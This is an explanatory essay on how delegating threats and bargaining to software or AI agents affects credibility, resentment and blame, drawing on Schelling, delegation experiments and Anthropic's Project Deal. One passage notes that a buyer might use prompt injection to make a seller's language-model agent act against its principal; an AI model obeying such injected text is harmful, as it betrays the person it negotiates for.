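# How delegating decisions to AI changes credibility and perceived hostility

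## What does it mean to hand a threat to a machine?

A delegated threat is one that someone or something other than the threatener will carry out. A government can set a computer to launch missiles if an enemy crosses a line, and an online seller can set software to turn down low offers while she sleeps. Delegating to a machine is attractive because fear of the consequences won't stop it from acting, so an opponent may believe a threat that he would doubt if a person had to carry it out. He may also resent the threat, and people may judge the threatener differently because a machine carried it out.

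Suppose a woman lists a used camera on eBay for $200. She would rather sell it for anything above $110 than keep it. One buyer is interested and would pay up to $190. According to eBay's *Adding Best Offer to your listing and sending offers to buyers*, a seller can set a minimum, and eBay then automatically declines any lower offer by email. She sets the minimum at $150. He offers $130, and eBay emails him a refusal.

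The seller here is the principal, the person, firm or state for whom someone or something else makes or carries out a decision. The software is the delegate, a role a human could also fill. The buyer is the target, the party at whom the principal directs a threat, demand or offer. The word "threat" applies even to a camera listing, because the seller is threatening to keep the camera, which would leave both of them worse off than a sale at $130.

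### Why the buyer might not believe it

If $130 really is his final offer, refusing it costs her $20. A buyer who knows this has good reason to expect her to give in. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made the general point that someone who threatens mutual harm has "no incentive to carry it out", either before the event or after.

She lacks a commitment, meaning a step that prevents her from departing from an announced course of action or penalizes her for doing so. If she could no longer accept $130, and the buyer knew it, he would have to choose between paying $150 and having no camera. He should pay, since he would still be $40 better off, and she would gain $20 by giving up the option to accept less.

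eBay's automatic refusal falls short of this. eBay does not tell buyers the limit, and after the software has declined an offer the seller can still send a counteroffer. The buyer can come back too, with up to three offers per item in most categories, so he can feel his way towards the number. What he has received is a quick no from a program, with a person behind it who may yet say yes. To turn it into a commitment, the seller would have to show him the limit and give up the counteroffer. Schelling was firm about the showing: a commitment that the other side cannot see is "a needless surrender of flexibility".

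### Two games

Reduced to its last offer, the camera sale is an ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Each gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. Here the sum is $80, the gap between her $110 and his $190. The buyer proposes and the seller responds. Each cell lists the proposer's gain first.

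| Offer | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $150 | $40, $40 | $0, $0 |
| Price of $130 | $60, $20 | $0, $0 |

A responder who cares only about money takes $20 over nothing. A proposer who expects this offers $130, or even $111, and ignores any threat to reject it. But if the responder has a delegate that must reject anything below an even split, and the proposer knows this, offering $130 earns the proposer nothing, while offering $150 earns him $40. The proposer doesn't need a delegate to commit to his offer, since the rules already make it final.

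In the game of chicken, neither player moves first. Each player gains by holding firm if the other yields, and both suffer most if neither yields. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Biologists call it the hawk-dove game, and some experimenters call it the snowdrift game. Driver A's payoff is listed first. The ranking of the payoffs makes this a game of chicken, and their exact sizes are only an example.

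| | Driver B yields | Driver B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Driver A holds firm | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

B does better to yield if A will hold firm (1 instead of 0), and to hold firm if A will yield (3 instead of 2). So there are two stable outcomes, each with one driver yielding, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. Let q be B's estimate of the chance that A will hold firm. On average, yielding is worth 2 − q to B and holding firm is worth 3(1 − q), so B should yield once q passes one half, even without being certain. A worse crash lowers that threshold. If a crash gave each driver −1,000 instead of 0, B should yield once q passed about one in a thousand.

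A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window raises q to 1. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compare this to a leader who gives a computer the power to launch nuclear weapons. The leader gives up most control but perhaps not all of it, since people would still have to design the system and switch it on, and they might be able to override it. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they end up in the worst cell in the table.

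### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists call the steering-wheel move tying hands, which means signalling resolve by making it costly or impossible to back down later. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) contrasts it with another way of being believed, sinking costs, which means spending something now that can't be recovered whatever happens next. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), the signaller pays a sunk cost immediately and unconditionally, but pays a tied-hands cost later, and only if it fails to carry out the threat.

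The camera seller could tie her hands by signing a promise to pay a friend $50 if she sells for less than $150. Accepting $130 would then leave her with $80, which is less than the $110 the camera is worth to her. Refusing becomes her best choice, and if she does refuse, the promise costs her nothing. She could instead sink a cost by paying $15 for a year's insurance on the camera. A seller desperate to be rid of it would be unlikely to do that, so the insurance suggests to the buyer that she isn't desperate. But if he offers $130, she still gains more by accepting than by refusing.

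The insurance is not quite a pure case, since it also makes keeping the camera a little more attractive, but few cases are pure. Moving troops towards a border is the textbook example of a sunk cost, and Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that it also ties hands. The state pays for the mobilisation regardless, but it also has less reason to back down because it is now likelier to win a war. An automated weapon would be a mixture too, because the money spent building it is sunk and only the missing override ties anyone's hands. An expensive machine that is easy to switch off may therefore be a much weaker commitment than it looks.

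Tying hands also has a drawback. If camera prices collapse next week and $120 becomes a good offer, the seller who signed the promise is stuck with her camera. A state that ties its hands can likewise end up in a war it would rather have stayed out of. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, counts handing the decision to a machine as one of five classic hand-tying tools, along with others such as alliance treaties and small "tripwire" forces stationed abroad. He argues that governments avoid really tying their hands because they want to keep a way out, and that they would rather sink costs. Fearon had concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying hands where they can. The two positions are compatible because Fearon's is about what would work best as a signal, while Reiter's is about what frightened governments actually do. But if Reiter is right, the fully automatic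 threat is mostly a thought experiment in military affairs, and even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to ensure retaliation after a nuclear strike, never gave a computer the power to start a nuclear war.

### Three kinds of machine, and who can stop them

How firmly a machine commits its principal to a threat depends on who can change what the machine does once it is running. Who can do so varies a good deal with the kind of machine.

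eBay's limit is a fixed rule: below $150, decline. The seller knows exactly what it will do, and so would the buyer if he could see it. He can't plead with it. She can overrule it, unless somebody has taken that power away from her. Schelling noticed trucks in the 1950s with signs announcing that the alarm and lock were "not subject to the driver's control". Threatening the driver of such a truck gets a robber nowhere. The person who could open it is somewhere else.

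The seller could instead use a trained system, a program that has learned from thousands of past sales to earn her as much as possible. Nobody wrote $150 into it, and it might refuse $130 on Monday and accept it on Friday, for reasons that neither she nor the buyer could reconstruct. She can switch it off or have someone retrain it, but she cannot easily promise what it will do in the meantime.

In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) describes this difficulty in weapons. A trained weapon's behaviour depends on the data and scenarios its makers used, and real combat often lies outside them. Engineers also have trouble tracing why the weapon acted as it did. Commanders keep one simple control, the switch into autonomous mode, and Sacks suggests that using it openly can signal determination because humans then no longer decide how to respond to a crossed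 red line. An enemy who can hack the code may also have some control over the weapon.

The newest kind of delegate is a language model that follows written instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's model, Claude, bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about goods, prices and bargaining style. The answers went into a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. One participant asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. The agents then haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking the employees for approval.

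Those employees could not intervene once trading began, but that did not necessarily commit their agents to a hard line. An instruction to drive a hard bargain leaves the agent a lot of discretion, and the agent reads everything the other side writes. A buyer who says he needs a camera for his daughter's school project might win a concession from a language model, though his story would not change a fixed price limit. He might also try prompt injection, which means inserting text that causes an agent to do something its principal does not want. Anthropic lists this among the security concerns such markets could raise.

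Some people have more authority over the agent than the seller does. In describing its constitution for Claude, Anthropic uses "principals" more broadly, to mean the company itself, the operators who build products on the model and the end users. A seller who announces that her agent will never go below $150 is to some extent vouching for all of them. A language model on its ordinary settings is probably the hardest of the three kinds of machine to use for a convincing, irreversible commitment.

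### Belief, surrender, resentment and blame

It is tempting to ask simply whether a delegated threat "works". That runs together several things that can come apart, even over one camera.

A threat's credibility is the target's estimate of how likely it is to be carried out if he defies it. Its effectiveness is whether he gives way. Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish the two in their study of nuclear threats, and they treat how threatening the target finds the country making the threats as a separate question. Let q now be the buyer's estimate of the chance that a final offer of $130 will fail, and assume that $150 is sure to succeed. Offering $130 is worth an average of $60(1 − q) to him, while offering $150 is worth a certain $40, so he gives way once q exceeds one third. If q starts at one half, and eBay then shows him the limit and removes the counteroffer, q rises to 1. The threat's credibility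 doubles, but its effectiveness doesn't change, because he would have offered $150 anyway.

A threat's effectiveness can change even when its credibility doesn't. Suppose two buyers hold the same belief about the software, with q at one quarter. Our original buyer offers $130, because that gamble is worth $45 to him on average and paying $150 is worth only $40. The second buyer has a wedding to photograph on Saturday and would pay up to $250. For him the gamble is worth $90 and paying $150 is worth $100, so he pays the $150.

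That belief can also be wrong. Sacks uses the term "tripwire bluff" for a blockade of autonomous vessels that the enemy believes will attack reliably, even though the vessels are untested or have performed inconsistently. The threat is still credible because credibility depends on what the target believes.

Perceived hostility is the target's belief that the principal means harm or is acting unfairly, as distinct from his belief about what will happen. Suppose two sellers show buyers the same lowest price for a camera. One explains in her listing that she owes her brother $150 for it, while the other writes that she does not deal with cheapskates. The buyer expects both to refuse a lower offer and may well pay both the same price, but he thinks worse of the second seller.

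His dislike may stop there, or it may lead him to retaliate, which means accepting a cost to harm someone in return for a threat, demand or injury. He would then walk away from a deal worth $40 to him so that she loses her $40 too. Schelling mentioned this possibility in passing when he imagined a buyer who has bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. He judged that the seller has lost, unless she is angry enough to withhold the house "in sheer spite". This makes it hard to tell why a threat failed, because a target who is certain the threat is real and furious about it may behave exactly like one who never believed it.

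Blame is punishment or condemnation of the principal, and it can come from people other than the target. Suppose the buyer is a teacher with $130 of school money who describes the refusal on a neighbourhood forum. The neighbours may call the seller mean if she typed the refusal herself, but grumble about software if an automatic email delivered it. That would be blame shifting, which means that a principal receives less punishment or condemnation because a delegate made the decision. The teacher knows who chose the limit and thinks equally badly of the seller either way.

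Delegating to a machine can also hurt the principal through the machine penalty. People treat a counterpart worse because they believe it is a machine or is represented by one. For example, a buyer who would readily have paid a person $150 might feel free to bargain as hard as possible with a program. The software could then spare the seller her neighbours' anger but get her a lower price.

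## When should a delegate make a threat more credible?

A delegate should make a threat more credible if the target can see what the delegate will do, the principal can't call the delegate off, and the delegate has some reason to carry out the threat. If any of these is missing, the target again has to guess what the principal would do, as the camera buyer did at first.

The reasoning goes back to Schelling, whose essay puts it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a negotiator is free to compromise, the other side can simply wait for them to give in. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, "not the book itself". He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

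A principal can commit to a position by giving an agent instructions that are hard to change. In one of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises a buyer to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this gains nothing by arguing for more, because the buyer has no authority to agree. An agent's own interests can also make a threat more credible. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may decide that it isn't worth the trouble, but an insurance company needs a reputation for suing because it will have to deal with future accidents.

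*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) also considers agents whom the principal picks for their temperament. Extortionists employ thugs and sadists because a victim can believe that such people would do things their employer might be unwilling to do. The book also gives a small numerical example of how delegating a decision can benefit the principal. The target moves first, and then the principal's side stays tough or goes soft. The numbers below are Schelling's, but the labels are not.

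| | Principal's side stays tough | Principal's side goes soft |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives way | principal 5, target 3, delegate 2 | principal 0, target 4, delegate 1 |
| Target holds out | principal 0, target 2, delegate 1 | principal 1, target 5, delegate 0 |

If the principal makes the second move himself, he goes soft when the target holds out, because he gets 1 that way and 0 by staying tough. The target expects this, so he holds out and gets 5. The delegate, however, earns more by staying tough whatever the target does. The target then gets 3 by giving way and 2 by holding out, so he gives way and the principal gets 5. Even if the principal has to pay the delegate's 2 himself, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he gets without a delegate.

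A fixed program doesn't need a salary or a nasty temperament to carry out a threat. The relevant question for a machine is how often it does what its makers intended, rather than whether it has a reason to obey.

### Showing the limit

Suppose two people play an ultimatum game over ten indivisible units. A responder who cares only about money will accept an offer of one unit. Now suppose she hands the decision to a delegate that rejects any offer below seven, and the proposer knows this.

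| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps, if the responder decides | Proposer keeps, if the delegate decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |

The proposer's best offer rises from 1 to 7. In theory, the responder could have set the limit at 9. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) point out in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that when only the responder can commit beforehand, the responder has the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game. However, the responders in their experiment were less aggressive than those incentives would predict.

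The higher the limit, the more confident the proposer must be that it is real before he will meet it. If he thinks there is a chance s that a limit of 7 is real, offering 1 earns him 9(1 − s) on average, while offering 7 earns him 3. He therefore offers 7 only if s is above two thirds. With a limit of 5, he offers 5 if s is above four ninths.

If the proposer doesn't know about the limit, he offers 1, the delegate turns it down and nobody gets anything. The responder would have done better without a delegate. She can work this out beforehand, so she has no reason to set a secret limit, and the proposer needn't worry that she has.

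*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) describes a similar contrast. Player A and then player B each demand part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if their demands together exceed it. If B will see A's demand before replying, A can demand nearly everything and leave B to settle for the rest. If B openly commits to not looking, A can't count on B to adjust, and Poulsen predicts an even split. But if A can't tell whether B has made that commitment, B's predicted share is again almost nothing.

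Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized the argument against secret commitments. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which neither side could gain by changing its own plan alone. Katz showed that secret contracts with agents do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent.

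He expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. A firm may pay its salespeople by commission because it can't watch them work. Outsiders who know that firms do this can expect aggressive selling without reading a contract, so a commission clause written for ordinary managerial reasons may commit the firm unintentionally.

Katz's result also leaves open that secret instructions may matter in games where one side moves first. "Offer 7" and "reject anything below 7" are a Nash equilibrium even when the responder plays for herself, because she loses nothing by planning to reject offers that never come. But she would accept an offer of 1 if it arrived, while a delegate might still reject it, even if its instructions were secret.

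*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) explores this gap with a game in which a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which gives him 1 and the responder 5. The responder can hire an agent on a tough contract, which pays for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, or on a weak contract, which pays for accepting any offer. The proposer can see that he faces an agent but can't see the contract. A low offer earns him 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so he makes the high offer only if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is below one fifth.

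In one equilibrium, the responder hires nobody because the proposer would assume that any agent would accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok find this unconvincing because the responder would have no reason to pay someone to do exactly what she would have done for free. If the proposer reasons this way, he infers from the hiring that the contract is tough and makes the high offer. She gains as long as the agent costs her less than 4 in total.

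This argument applies poorly to software. It assumes that delegating is costly and deliberate, but an eBay seller can delegate by ticking a box, at almost no cost, and may do so only to avoid staying awake. Even with human agents, the inference can go the other way. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers thought a responder's delegate was more willing to accept tough offers.

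*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other situations in which delegation benefits the principal even though the opponent can't observe it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may repeat, and how likely the opponent is to find out. Repetition is probably the most useful of these for software. A buyer who knows that a program has turned down a hundred low offers doesn't need to see its code.

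A target who sometimes sees the contract clearly is in a different position from one who always sees it imperfectly. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) cites a 1995 result by Kyle Bagwell that any noise in what the second player observes removes the advantage of moving first. The intuition is that a target who feels sure what the principal will do attributes any surprising signal to noise, so the principal has no reason to do anything surprising.

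When contracts are fully visible, however, theory predicts little because so many outcomes are possible. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that if both sides can use delegates and everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome (one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse) can become the only equilibrium. Visible delegates can therefore lock in an even split as firmly as a split of 7 and 3, since both are Pareto optimal.

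The target must also be able to tell afterwards whether the delegate carried out the threat. Schelling gives the example of the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan. In 1950 the agency announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The agency had not yet set the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked later whether a country had lost any aid, and the threat was hard to take seriously.

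### Calling it off

The camera seller's promise to pay a friend $50 if she sells for less than $150 may not hold her to that price, because the buyer can offer the friend $5 to cancel the promise. The friend should be glad to accept, since the friend gets nothing if there is no sale. The seller then accepts $130.

Schelling saw this weakness in his own example. A contract with a third party moves the negotiation to that party, so it helps only if the third party is hard to reach or has little reason to concede. He suggested making bets with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

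Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. The contract is meant to keep production high if the rival enters. But once the rival has entered, the firm and the workers can both gain by agreeing to produce less. If everyone has the same information, the rival foresees this and the contract doesn't deter it. If the firm or the workers know something the other doesn't, they may fail to agree on a change, so the threat can remain credible.

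*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, by Gerratana and Koçkesen, gives a simple example. A newcomer gets 0 by staying out of a market. By entering, it gets 2 if the incumbent accommodates it and −1 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent earns more by accommodating, so the newcomer enters. Suppose the incumbent signs a contract to pay an outsider extra whenever it accommodates, enough to cancel the gain. This keeps the newcomer out if nobody can alter the contract, but not if the incumbent and the outsider can freely rewrite it. Private information about the incumbent's costs makes rewriting somewhat harder, but in this example a high-cost incumbent still has to accommodate. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) examines more generally which threats survive renegotiation, and finds that a visible contract can still help if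 it supports a strategy that the parties would not later agree to change.

Delays in renegotiating a delegate's contract can also help make a threat credible. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics studied a seller whose intermediary can break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate the intermediary's own contract. Because renegotiation takes time, part of the commitment remains, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough.

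Neither obstacle does much to stop a seller who runs her own negotiating program, because she can change its limit in seconds without persuading anybody. The program therefore binds her little more than a promise to herself would. For it to bind her, somebody else has to control it, such as a marketplace that refuses to change a limit while an offer is open. The buyer may then try to sway the marketplace, which brings back the problem with the friend.

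Physical arrangements sometimes avoid this. Schelling describes police officers who carry books of numbered tickets that don't allow erasures. An officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, and after that the driver has nothing to gain by threatening the officer.

### A threat in numbers

We can use a small model with illustrative numbers to examine belief, surrender and resentment together. A principal demands something from a target and threatens to have a machine punish him if he refuses. Complying is worth 0 to the target. If he refuses, he gains g = 4 when the machine doesn't carry out the threat and loses L = 16 when it does. The threat's credibility, p, is his estimate of the chance that the machine will carry it out.

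On average, defying is worth (1 − p)g − pL. The target complies when this is below zero, that is, when p is greater than g/(g + L), or 4/20 = 0.20. Schelling derived the same condition for a target who stands to gain 1 or lose X, with a threshold of 1/(1 + X). A target can therefore comply even when he thinks the threat probably won't be carried out.

Now suppose he finds the demand hostile, and the act of defying it is worth h = 2 to him whatever the machine does. He then complies only if p exceeds (g + h)/(g + L), or 6/20 = 0.30. It takes experiments to tell whether people really value defiance this way.

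A machine may also punish a compliant target by mistake. If it does so with probability a = 0.05, this adds aL = 0.8 to his expected loss from complying. The threshold becomes (g + h + aL)/(g + L), or 6.8/20 = 0.34. Even a frightening machine would give targets no reason to comply if it punished them equally often whether or not they complied.

Schelling also considered accidents. In his example, a driver threatens to crash the car unless an armed hitchhiker throws away his gun. The driver has to speed up to make the threat, so they may crash before the hitchhiker can respond. Schelling left the target's threshold unchanged, which is right if the accident comes before the target chooses, because the risk is then the same whether he complies or refuses. But the threshold rises if the danger remains after he complies.

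The target also has to judge whether the machine is binding. Let b be the probability he assigns to this. If the machine is binding, it carries out the threat with probability q = 0.95, allowing for breakdowns. If it isn't, the principal decides, and carries out the threat with probability r = 0.05. The target's overall estimate that the threat will be carried out is then p = bq + (1 − b)r = 0.05 + 0.90b.

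| What the target takes into account | p must exceed | b must exceed, about |
|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Also the value of defiance | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Also the risk of a mistaken strike | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The required beliefs are low because the punishment is four times the prize. If g were 16 and L were 4, the target would need b to be about 0.83 even without resentment or mistakes. Doubts about the machine therefore matter most when the threat is small compared with what the principal asks the target to give up. The last row assumes that the mistakes happen whether or not the machine is binding. If only a binding machine makes them, the required belief is about 0.29.

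A target with a b of 0.25, and therefore a p of 0.275, complies if h is 0 but defies if h is 2. Delegation can even make a threat more credible but less effective. Suppose a target complies because he thinks the principal, acting in person, would carry out the threat with probability 0.22. The principal then delegates the threat to a machine that the target thinks has a 0.1 probability of being binding. His p rises to about 0.29, but if the delegation also offends him enough to raise h to 2, he needs a p of 0.30 to comply, so he defies. Once h reaches 15, he defies however likely he thinks the machine is to be binding, because p can never exceed 0.95.

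The principal has reason to prefer the weakest threat that works. Schelling observed that a threat, unlike a promise, is most burdensome to its maker when it fails. If the target might defy the threat regardless, the principal is better off threatening a probability of disaster just above the threshold. A program can do this by drawing a random number and striking one time in four. That is enough to deter a target who believes in the program and has no resentment, and the principal runs a quarter of the risk of threatening a certain strike. But a threat this weak leaves little margin for resentment, and the same program fails once h reaches 2.

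### When both sides commit

In every case so far, one side commits itself while the other stays free to respond. Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. Whoever says it first wins, since the other side can only take the offer or leave it. He then imagined the two sides bargaining by letter. Each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and if the offers don't match, there is no deal.

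Programs can deadlock in the same way. If the proposer's program in the ten-unit game can't offer more than 4, and the responder's program can't accept less than 7, both get nothing. The threat model also doesn't apply to a target who has already bound himself to defy, because he has no decision left for p to influence. A principal who commits to punishing him only makes the bad outcome certain.

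This gives each side a reason to commit early and ignore the other's commitment. It also gives each a reason to hold back, in case the other has already committed. If both commit and get stuck, both would like to undo their commitments, but each way of doing so leads to a different deal, so they may not agree on how. An override would help then, but if the target had known about it, the threat would have been weaker from the start.

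In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side can stick to its own or back down, with a penalty that grows the further it retreats. Suppose the penalty is one unit for each unit of retreat, and deadlock leaves both with nothing. If A demands 7 out of 10 and B demands 5, they overlap by 2. B can retreat to 3, lose 2 to the penalty and keep 1, which is better than deadlock. If A demands 9 instead, B would have to retreat to 1 and lose 4, so B does better to stick, and A's larger demand has strengthened B's commitment.

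In the full model, the two sides can try again after a deadlock, and they eventually divide everything. If they know each other well enough never to settle for a plan that both would want to change, they agree at once. As the penalty for backing down becomes extremely large, only one division remains possible, and it depends on how patient they are and how their penalties compare. This makes mutual commitment less worrying, but Dutta assumes that each side knows the other's patience and penalty, whereas Schelling's letter writers did not know what the other had signed.

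Mutual commitment can also do harm without any deadlock. Huck and colleagues describe two firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. A manager who gets a bonus for sales will produce more, and a rival who sees the contract should respond by producing less. In theory, the owners earn the following profits, with the row owner's profit listed first.

| | Other owner pays for profit only | Other owner adds a sales bonus |
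|---|---|---|
| Owner pays for profit only | 400, 400 | 260, 450 |
| Owner adds a sales bonus | 450, 260 | 290, 290 |

Each owner does better with the aggressive contract whatever the other does. When both choose it, each ends up with 290 instead of 400. (The owners in Huck and colleagues' experiment rarely chose it.)

### What software changes

A program's owner can publish its code, and a target who can read it may learn exactly how the program will respond to every offer. A person has no comparable way to prove that she will refuse $130. Publishing the code therefore comes closer than using any human agent to what the theory assumes, which is that the target can see the delegate's instructions.

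The target still has to know that the published code is the code that is running. As Schelling noted, someone can send a signed cheque by post but can't prove over the telephone that a cheque has a genuine signature. A principal can publish one program and run another, publish the right program without disclosing a password that overrides it, or change the program's instructions between the threat and the reply. If the program relies on an outside supplier's language model, an update may also change how it follows the same instructions, even if nobody means to weaken the threat. The target's suspicion of any of these is enough to lower b, even if it is mistaken.

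Openness also has a drawback. Schelling pointed out that proving you have a powerful weapon may mean showing the enemy how to defend against it. A buyer who can read the seller's code learns that it will refuse $149 but never hold out for $151, and he may find a flaw that lets him pay less.

Code can also make its own behaviour depend on the other side's code, which is awkward for a human agent to do. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes earlier research in which each player submits a device that can cooperate if the opponent's device does the same and punish the opponent if it doesn't. When the devices are computer programs, researchers call a stable pair of them a program equilibrium.

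The two owners could each earn 400 instead of 290 by publishing the same program. It pays the owner's manager for profit alone if the other owner's program is identical, and adds the sales bonus otherwise. An owner who submits anything else faces an aggressive manager and can earn at most 290. Neither has to trust the other, provided that each can verify what the other is running.

The same device becomes extortion if the first owner's program pays for profit only when the other owner does so too and also hands over 100. The other owner would keep 300 by complying and earn 290 by refusing, so he complies if he cares only about money, and the first owner ends up with 500. The code is as easy to inspect as before and the commitment is as firm, but the victim gains only 10 by complying. If refusing is worth more than that to him, both firms earn 290. The same happens if both owners publish the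 demand and each waits for the other to pay.

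## Do committed delegates win better terms in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, a responder earns more when she can lock in the minimum offer she will accept and show it to the proposer. But she gets only about half the money, when in theory she should get nearly all of it. Some principals also gain from delegates who don't commit them to anything, so a better deal after delegating doesn't show that commitment was the cause.

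### A limit nobody can lower

In the cleanest test of commitment, which used no hired delegates, Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play an ultimatum game in which pairs divided €12. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer received €2 and the responder received nothing, so together they lost €10. Each student played one of three versions of the game for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round.

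In the ordinary version, the responder entered the lowest offer she would accept, and the proposer made his offer without seeing her minimum. In the second version, he saw it first. She could raise it afterwards but not lower it, and the computer refused any offer below it. This is roughly eBay's automatic refusal, but with a visible limit and no counteroffer. In the third version, both players chose minimums at the same time, and each saw the other's before the proposer made his offer.

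If both players care only about money, the responder in the second version should set her minimum at €10, since that leaves the proposer €2 and he can't get more by refusing. No responder did this, and the most common choice was €6, half of the total. Seven proposers, by contrast, asked for €10 or more for themselves, 39 times in total.

The table shows each side's average earnings by the last round. The figures are regression estimates, so the bottom row adds up to slightly more than €12.

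| Version | Responder earned | Proposer earned | In theory (responder, proposer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer can't see the minimum | €3.6 | €5.9 | €0, €12 |
| Only the responder commits | €5.9 | €5.7 | €10, €2 |
| Both commit | €6.0 | €6.1 | €10, €2 |

Being able to commit raised the responder's earnings by about €2.30 and lowered the proposer's by almost nothing. Most of her gain came from deals that would otherwise have collapsed. In the ordinary version, the two players together earned about €9.50, so roughly one bargain in four must still have been failing after 15 rounds of practice. Working back from these averages, a proposer in the ordinary version kept about €7.20 when he got a deal, while one who faced a visible limit kept only about €6 but nearly always got a deal.

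The visible limit shifted the split by more than a euro, but it also told the proposer exactly what the responder would accept, and that information may explain part of the shift. A responder might get some of the same effect by announcing a minimum the proposer believed, even if she could still change her mind. Chlaß and Miettinen did not test a minimum that was visible but revocable, so their results can't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of information.

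In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), responders chose the minimum offer they would accept and a penalty for backing down from it, and proposers saw both. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make backing down pointless. But responders often chose a penalty too small to hold them to their minimum, so people may not commit fully even when full commitment is available and effective.

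The Jena responders understood the purpose of a visible limit. By the last round, they set minimums about €2.70 higher when the proposer could see them than when he couldn't. Hidden minimums also fell with practice, which is consistent with the argument against secret limits.

### Why did they stop at half?

A dislike of unequal splits can't fully explain why committed responders held back. Their incentives match those of ordinary proposers, so the dislike should have restrained both groups about equally. But the proposers held back less, and their demands grew about three times as fast over the rounds as the committed responders'.

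Another possibility is that people make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose less money by doing so. If the responder leaves a proposer with €2.50, the proposer loses only 50 cents by refusing, so he may well refuse, and a sensible responder will ask for less. Chlaß and Miettinen accept that this fits the second version of their game, but it doesn't fit the third, where the proposers committed too. In that version, a proposer can never do better by committing than by waiting to see the responder's limit and then matching it. Error-prone but self-interested proposers should therefore have committed less than the responders did, but by the end the two sides' commitments were indistinguishable.

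Chlaß and Miettinen prefer explanations in which people care about the choices that others leave them. A limit of €6 still lets the proposer reach an equal split, but a limit of €8 rules that out, and he may spite the responder for it. Students who tended to argue from equal rights on a test of moral reasoning behaved as this account predicts. That is suggestive, though €6 is also the most obvious number to choose when dividing €12.

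The easy midpoint probably helped in the third version as well. The students risked the same deadlock as Schelling's letter writers, but they learned to avoid it. By the last rounds, nearly everyone in both roles was committing to €5 or €6, and almost every pair reached a deal. Two firms arguing over a patent have no such obvious midpoint, and they don't get 16 attempts to learn how to avoid deadlock.

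When only the responder could commit, commitment raised her earnings to about the proposer's level. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that she earned more than the proposer, but their own test found no difference between the two over all 16 rounds.

### Delegates who commit nobody to anything

Fershtman and Gneezy studied human delegates in the ultimatum game. One of their main results, which has nothing to do with commitment, is that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether the experimenters required them to delegate or merely allowed it.

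*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) reports a later experiment of the same kind, in which proposers could set what the delegate would earn for each possible offer. A proposer could therefore give the delegate a reason to be tough by paying more for a stingy offer than for a fair one, and the offers moved away from an equal split.

The delegate did not make the proposer's position more binding, because the rules already make any offer final. It must therefore have changed either what the proposer's side was willing to ask for or what the responder was willing to accept.

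Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, suggest two reasons why responders might accept less: they can no longer blame the proposer for the unfair offer, or they are reluctant to punish the delegate. Huck and colleagues suggest instead that a third player makes the game feel more competitive, so people behave more like the money-minded players that theory assumes. The proposer's share would rise under all three explanations, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The explanations have different implications for software. A program earns no wages, so responders don't have to worry about hurting it. If reluctance to punish the delegate was the main cause, a proposer who replaced the delegate with a program would lose the benefit.

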